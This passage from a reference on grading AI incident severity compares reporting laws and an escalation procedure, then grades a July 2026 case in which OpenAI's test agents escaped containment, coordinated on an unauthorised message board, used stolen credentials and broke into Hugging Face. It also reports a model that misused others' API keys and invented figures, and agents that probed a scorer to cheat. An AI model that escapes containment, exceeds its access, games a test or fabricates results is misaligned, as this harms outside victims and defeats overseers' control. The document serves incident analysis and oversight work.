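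DORA also requires firms to count related incidents together. Suppose a software fault at a bank with two million clients blocks payments for 40,000 of them and costs the bank €40,000. The fault crosses neither threshold. If it recurs twice within six months, each time costing another €40,000 and affecting a different 40,000 clients, the totals reach 120,000 clients and €120,000, and the bank has to report the three failures as one major incident. Firms have to check for such patterns every month, which makes DORA the only one of these rules that requires regular review of incidents that once looked minor.

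Its reporting procedure is also the closest to a re-rating system. A firm must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours and a final one within another month. If the firm finds that the incident never met the criteria, it must report the reclassification to the regulator.

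| Rule | Applies from | What has to follow the first report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice | A complete report if the first was incomplete, with no fixed deadline |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | Updates every four weeks, then a final report |
| SB 53 | January 2026 | Nothing, though the developer may amend its report |
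| DORA | January 2025 | An intermediate and a final report, and a notice of any downgrade |

Banks can follow DORA's rules because they can count the clients affected, the hours of disruption and the euros lost. Copying DORA's numerical thresholds into an AI law wouldn't be enough, because a developer can't as easily count the people a chatbot has misled.

### A test on ten incidents

To design their escalation procedure, Gomez and colleagues drew on DORA, public health and other fields. They considered 27 possible factors and kept eight criteria. An assessor works through them in order:

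1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Did the AI help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor grades them together.
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
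6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near-miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

A yes to question 3 leads straight to "escalate", as does level 4 or 5 harm that crosses borders. A revealing near-miss or a cross-border problem that isn't severe enough to escalate leads to "alert". An incident is a "discard" if AI played no part in causing it, an exclusion applies, or it reaches the end of the questions without triggering either outcome.

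The team left out the intentions of the people involved because responders can rarely establish them early on. The World Health Organization's rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. The US guidance on control incidents, however, excludes actions that an attacker directed.

These were the results for the ten incidents:

| Incident | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A Chinese-linked group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for cyber-espionage in several countries | Escalate |
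| Grok users made sexualised images of real people | Escalate |
| Researchers got into the exposed Moltbook database | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities broke up an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| The Israeli army reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard |
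| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-generated news | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites planted Russian propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

Either of the first two questions can rule out a case. The first ruled out the school shooting because AI had offered a chance to detect the danger but was not a cause of it. The second ruled out the military case because of a legal exclusion.

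Some of the results depended on judgement. The Grok images and the psychological harm both reached "escalate" through question 5 after the team grouped many small events, even though neither got above level 3 in any single category. An assessor who followed the scale literally would have rated both below level 4 and might have issued only an alert. Nobody has identified the operator of the coding agent that attacked the maintainer, and one could argue that its developer had lost control, which would have meant "escalate".

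The test is small, and the people who designed the procedure also chose and graded the incidents. They had no independent answers to check their results against. Even if all ten results were right and the incidents were a random sample, the procedure's true error rate could still be about 25%. The two Russian cases overlap because they share an entry in the AI Incident Database. Because the team picked incidents from high-risk areas, the test can't show how often the procedure would escalate something trivial. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently and suggest exercises with a wider range of participants.

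### Why current laws may miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with the AI Act and SB 53, and found four features of the laws that they expect to leave serious incidents unreported. They based this on reading the laws, and didn't apply each law to the ten incidents to count how many it missed.

Most of the legal triggers require harm that has already happened. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon, or discover that the model's weights have been stolen, but it won't see what the user or thief does next. Gomez and colleagues think a report should come before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. Their third question covers such cases, much like the pre-harm triggers in public health. The criticism that rules wait for harm applies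 less to the EU's Code of Practice, because it sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches.

SB 53 counts casualties and damage from a single incident and has no rule for adding incidents together, so a developer could see thousands of similar small harms without having to report any of them.

It is hard to decide within 15 days whether an incident breached a fundamental right. A developer would have to list the relevant laws, work out what breaches each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. SB 53's numerical thresholds are easier to check, but they miss smaller harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a data breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which is far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 narrows this gap by also covering a single injury if it results from a loss of control.

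Laws about incidents are written for events that happen on a particular day. Psychological harm from chatbots has no beginning or end. It occurs continuously, at a low rate, among a very large number of users. Gomez and colleagues call this a *standing condition*. Counting it as an incident would trigger constant alerts, but if the rules exclude it, no one ever has to report it.

Better thresholds alone wouldn't solve these problems. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a blog post about the project, Gomez and Machado add that the necessary information is often scattered. Some influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists found them. For most other types of incident, the developer is almost the only one who sees the early signs, and it has the least reason to report them. Gomez and colleagues cite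 this as a reason to make reporting mandatory.

### Monitoring harm that never stops

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues borrow an approach from banks, which expect to lose some money to fraud every month and investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. A developer could likewise monitor how common a harm is and report an abnormal rise.

This would take three steps. Developers would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI found mental-health risk factors in about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users. Anthropic studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than one in 1,000. These measures overlap but differ, so nobody can compare or combine them. Developers would then need to measure continuously, since both figures come from one-off studies. Only then could someone set a threshold, such as a sudden spike or a rise that lasts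 several months.

Detecting a smaller rise takes more data. Suppose a developer checks a random million users each week, and 0.07% normally show the risk factors. It should find about 700, with a standard deviation of about 26, so a count of 780 would be a clear warning. If it checked only 10,000 users, it would expect 7, with a standard deviation of 2.6, and the rate would have to double before the change stood out. Public incident databases have far fewer cases than that, so Gomez and colleagues expect reliable baselines to require data from several developers.

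A tolerance can also let a slow rise go unreported. If a developer resets its baseline every quarter and reports only increases above 10%, the rate could grow by 5% a quarter without triggering a report. After three years it would be 80% higher (1.05^12 ≈ 1.8). A fixed baseline would reveal the cumulative increase. The number of people harmed can also grow with use while the rate stays flat, and a stable rate may have been too high from the start. A regulator would therefore need upper limits on the rate and on the number of people harmed, as well as a tolerance for change.

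### What AI companies publish about their own levels

The best-known levels at AI companies grade models, not incidents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for a model's capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels also cover models and the safeguards they need.

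An incident can still affect such a level indirectly. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's risk assessments can draw on investigations of serious incidents. But these frameworks are designed to prevent very large harms. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would fall below that threshold, although it would exceed California's threshold for a catastrophe and rate as level 3, "substantial", in the MIT anchors.

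For incidents, OpenAI published a separate procedure on 16 September 2026, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Investigators establish what happened, what is still unknown and whether anyone outside the company was affected. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

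| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, perhaps with outside parties to notify | No fixed date |

A track describes how much work a case needs, not how severe it is. A harmful incident with an obvious cause could be ready for disclosure within days, while a harmless but puzzling one could take months.

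The six reports OpenAI released with the framework show how much cases can differ. In one, described in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a model looking for earnings figures used other people's exposed API keys (passwords for software) without permission. It didn't find the figures, so it made them up. In another, a model had worked out an answer about the sizes of lakes and uploaded its own file to the internet so it could cite a source. Most people would rate the first as worse, but the track assigned to each case wouldn't show this. OpenAI warned that the six cases didn't reflect the full range or severity of what the framework covers, or how often such behaviour occurs.

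The framework should still make early reports more common. OpenAI used to wait until it had several cases to publish together, or added them to the documents for a new model. It now intends to publish even when it hasn't fully fixed the behaviour. It also says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

Other companies' incident reports also describe severity without assigning a level that readers could compare. For example, Anthropic's phrase "minimal real-world impact" doesn't correspond to a level on any scale. Its draft jailbreak scale grades techniques rather than what an agent did.

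The weakest part of OpenAI's procedure is that its slowest track has no deadline. Cases that affect outsiders are especially likely to end up on that track, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the company would have put the Hugging Face breach there. A full account of such a case may well take months, but OpenAI could promise a short first notice within six business days on every track, with a provisional harm grade and a date for the next update.

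## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach graded as evidence arrived

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The facts came out over more than two months, which makes the breach a good case for trying out several scales. The grades below are this reference's own exercise, and no company or agency issued them. Each grade is based only on what the public knew on its date.

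- *Realised harm* uses the five MIT levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The worst category decides the grade, and the cost of investigating and repairing the damage counts as financial loss.
- *Potential harm* uses the INES table for defence in depth, which runs from 0 to 3 and depends on the worst possible accident and the safeguards left.
- *Escalation* uses the three outcomes that Gomez and colleagues tested: escalate, alert or discard.

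| Date | What became public | Realised harm | Potential harm | Escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in by AI agents of unknown origin | 2 | 2 | Alert |
| 21 July | OpenAI attributes it to its own models | 2 | 3 | Escalate |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds four accounts on four other services | 2 | 3 | Escalate |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish long reports | 3 | 3 | Escalate |
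| 25 September | Researchers at Parse publish a reconstruction | 3 | 3 | Escalate |

### 16 July: an unknown attacker

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean. It was still checking whether the attacker had reached customer data. An AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, but Hugging Face didn't know which model powered it.

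Nobody had reported a leak of personal data, so the privacy grade is level 1. The financial grade is 2, because outside forensic specialists, rebuilt machines and staff working round the clock almost certainly cost more than $10,000. A rater who doesn't count such costs as a direct loss would give level 1 overall. In both cases, the rater should have marked the harm to customers "not yet assessed".

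For potential harm, the worst credible accident would have been the attacker altering models or software that other people download from Hugging Face, which could have spread widely. Two safeguards seemed to guard against this: the company's detection system, and the separation between the clusters the attacker had entered and the public material. A potential major accident with two safeguards rates a 2. A more sceptical rater might doubt the separation, since the attacker had stolen credentials, and give a 3. Another might refuse to use the table because INES excludes malicious acts and this looked like one.

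The escalation result is also debatable. AI had clearly helped cause the breach, but there was no sign that a developer had lost control. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, compared the breach with earlier attacks in which AI had written code or automated individual tasks, and a reader would naturally have assumed that a human criminal was behind it too. "Alert" fits because the attack came close to something worse and revealed a weakness that other platforms might share. A stricter rater could argue that a successful break-in isn't a near-miss and choose "discard".

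### 21 July: the attacker was a test

OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents had run on a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The company had been measuring the models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off.

This added almost nothing to the known harm, but it changed the other two grades. Agents had left their containment environment and attacked an outside company, which is a loss of developer control. Under Gomez and colleagues' procedure, that leads to "escalate" regardless of the harm. The potential harm is a 3 because OpenAI's isolation had failed and its usual filters were off, so only Hugging Face's own defences remained.

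A rater could still defend a rating of "alert", because OpenAI had shut the test down and the attack on Hugging Face was over. But no single party could see the whole chain of events, which is one of the reasons Gomez and Machado give for escalating early. Hugging Face had seen the attack but didn't know its source, and OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack even though the source was in its own systems.

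The day before, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If the two cases shared a root cause, a rater would have had to grade them together.

### 28 July: more victims, same grades

A week later, OpenAI reported that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, using credentials that anyone could find online. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the other two. OpenAI had also found a few accounts that its models had entered during other evaluations, but nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

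None of the grades changed, because four accounts are far below the limit of 1,000 people for a level-2 privacy breach, potential harm was already at the cap, and "escalate" is the highest outcome. The owners of those accounts still needed to know, but a body that notified people only when a grade changed would not have told them.

### 26 August: the long reports

OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and a second report, by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Together they changed one of the three grades by one level, whereas OpenAI's short post of 21 July had changed two.

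METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them (58%) joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, however, and if the total was 20,000, the attackers made up about 3.5% of it.

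The number of agents matters for potential harm but not for realised harm, which would be the same if one agent had done everything. Agents that share discoveries can get past a safeguard that would stop any one of them, so a safeguard that passed a test against single agents may not count as a full layer.

OpenAI's technical report gave a fuller account of the damage at Hugging Face. Agents had:

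- run commands on 41 production servers
- downloaded four private code repositories
- taken credentials for the company's cloud, code and messaging systems
- copied some private data into public datasets
- changed a private code repository, though the change never reached released software

Hugging Face's first account, in July, mentioned "several credentials," which understated the scope. The privacy grade still stays at 1 because the private data described in the report were largely material for testing AI models, not personal records. A rater who counts exposed login credentials as identifiable data would raise it to 2.

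The financial grade rises to 3 because the total cost probably passed $1 million, though nobody has published a figure. METR estimates that its investigation alone used about $400,000 of free API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models). Both companies also paid for forensic work, and OpenAI started a full rebuild of a research cluster that agents had taken over on 19 July. Part of the rise comes from money the companies spent after the first grade. A rater who leaves out response costs would still give level 1 or 2.

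The figures of 1,200 and 700 are estimates. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information, although METR says no unexplained redaction mattered to its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and METR says those agents are often unreliable.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Some of these may share a root cause with the breach, and grouping them could raise the realised harm above what any one of them caused.

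### Corrections that changed no grade

In July, OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to get the test answers. In August, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. None of the three scales uses motive, so this correction did not affect the ratings, although it matters a great deal for preventing another attack.

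Another correction concerned detection. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which a reader could easily take to mean that the team had caught the attack. According to the OpenAI report, the alert came on 19 July, six days after the agents' last known activity at Hugging Face, and concerned OpenAI's own systems. A rater who had counted OpenAI's monitoring as a safeguard on 21 July would have had to remove it from the assessment in August.

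The last addition came on 25 September. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* notes that Parse's researchers found nearly a million shortened web links that the agents had created for the attack, and evidence that the agents had tried to read Hugging Face's private Slack messages. Some of the attempts in the reconstruction may have failed. OpenAI responded that the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating. Without evidence of further damage, there was no reason to raise the rating for realised harm, despite the number of links.

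### The labels that others used

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the breach "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The company's July post called it "unprecedented", and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, where she called it a major warning shot that might be the last.

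These descriptions are compatible with a realised harm of 2 or 3. "Unprecedented" describes how new an event is, and a warning shot matters because of what may follow. Readers who treat the descriptions as severity grades will overestimate the breach's damage, but "level 2" alone may not convey why the investigators were worried.

*OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, an entry in the OECD's monitor, gives the breach the formal severity label "AI incident", one step below "serious incident". The AI-generated explanation classes the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure. That classification is doubtful for a site that hosts models and datasets, although harm to property could justify the same label. The entry also states that no customer data was stolen. This was at least overstated, because OpenAI's August report describes an agent downloading a private 731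 MB file from a user's account.

The monitor has at least two more entries about the same events:

- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* describes a breach of "four other platforms". OpenAI had reported four accounts on four services, with no sign of wider damage to those services.
- OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* combines the breach with events at Meta and Anthropic, and adds an official investigation by Alabama.

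The second and third entries add harm to human or fundamental rights, which the first doesn't list, and neither has a severity label. Anyone who counts entries will count this breach three times and miss the separate events at other companies that the third entry also includes. The total can therefore be too high for one kind of event and too low for another. Heavily covered events are probably the most likely to be duplicated, because the monitor stops adding articles to an event after four days.

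The AI Incident Database keeps a single record of the breach, with 12 reports and an editor's dated notes, which makes the incident much easier to count and follow. But the notes have no entries between 21 July and 25 September, and the description still describes the agents as reaching test solutions and omits METR's different account of their motive. This can also affect the MIT tracker's severity grades, because its language model can grade only what the database's records contain.

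### Was the model "Critical"?

A few days after OpenAI's announcement, the debate shifted from the event to the models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, quoted several people who thought the models had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The framework commits OpenAI to halting development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

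This threshold grades what a model can do, whereas the three scales above grade what happened in July. A Critical model causes no incident if nobody connects it to other systems, and a much weaker model can cause a serious one if someone gives it a password it shouldn't have. Safeguards can also make an incident less likely without changing the model's skills. In tests after the breach, OpenAI found that models could become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions.

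The breach is still strong but incomplete evidence of the models' capability. According to METR, the agents reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone. The threshold, however, describes a model, not a group of several hundred agents. The agents also used credentials that people had left exposed online. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the policy put the models over the threshold. But he told Nolan that the policy requires exploits "of all severity levels", and that it was unclear whether the ones in the breach would qualify.

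OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question. On 28 July it promised a review under the Preparedness Framework, but its August summary contains no ruling on the models behind the breach. The summary mentions only that "Astra-class" models, a newer group, "may have cyber-critical capabilities". On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. This implies that OpenAI hadn't rated the earlier models Critical. It may have judged them to be below that level, or it may never have made a formal decision.

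The answer made little practical difference for the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had stopped all training and use of it by 25 July. It mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could still use. That model had a smaller part in the breach, so the case for calling it Critical is weaker.

### Warning signs before the breach

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks, as the OpenAI report shows:

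| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and internet access that the tests didn't allow | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network | On-call staff linked it to a hacking test and advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |

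On realised harm, the first two signs would have been rated level 1 and the third perhaps level 2, for the cost of the repair. That scale would have given nobody a reason to stop, but the other two would have. By 5 July, agents had defeated part of their isolation and the usual filters were off, which left one or two layers of protection and gives a potential harm rating of 2 or 3. The rule on loss of developer control arguably applied as early as May. OpenAI later found that on 26 May, agents had used the exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to write to that site, although it has no evidence of a link to the July attack.

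Stopping the tests on 5 July would have made this attack impossible while they were off, because METR traces it to test runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. Suppose a two-week pause cost $100,000 and would avoid a $2 million breach. Under the cost-loss rule, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of a breach is above 5%. After agents had just taken over one internal service, it would have been hard to argue that the chance was lower. But the person deciding would also have needed to know what another team had seen in May, and a severity scale can't provide that information if nobody passes it on.

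A second opportunity came after Hugging Face's disclosure, when an "alert" on 16 July could have asked every developer running hacking tests to compare its logs with Hugging Face's. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared notes on 20 July, the name of an OpenAI server turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. If they had compared notes three days earlier, OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they took over its research cluster on 19 July. This assumes that Hugging Face had already found the server's name by then, which neither company has confirmed.

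OpenAI is now writing severity-based triggers for behaviour such as attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. For the most severe alerts, staff have to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because OpenAI used what it had learned from the breach to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, which makes the breach an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be.

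Hindsight affects the grades in this section too. Knowing how July ended makes it easy to pick out the alerts that warned of it, and the case is documented in such detail because it ended badly. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so an alert like the one on 27 June may be routine. If OpenAI had 200 such alerts a year and one led to a breach, the chance of a breach after any one alert was 0.5%, and by the same calculation the on-call staff were right to let the run continue. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts led to no breach. The takeover that staff found on 5 July was presumably much rarer, which makes the decision to restart the tests two days later harder to defend.
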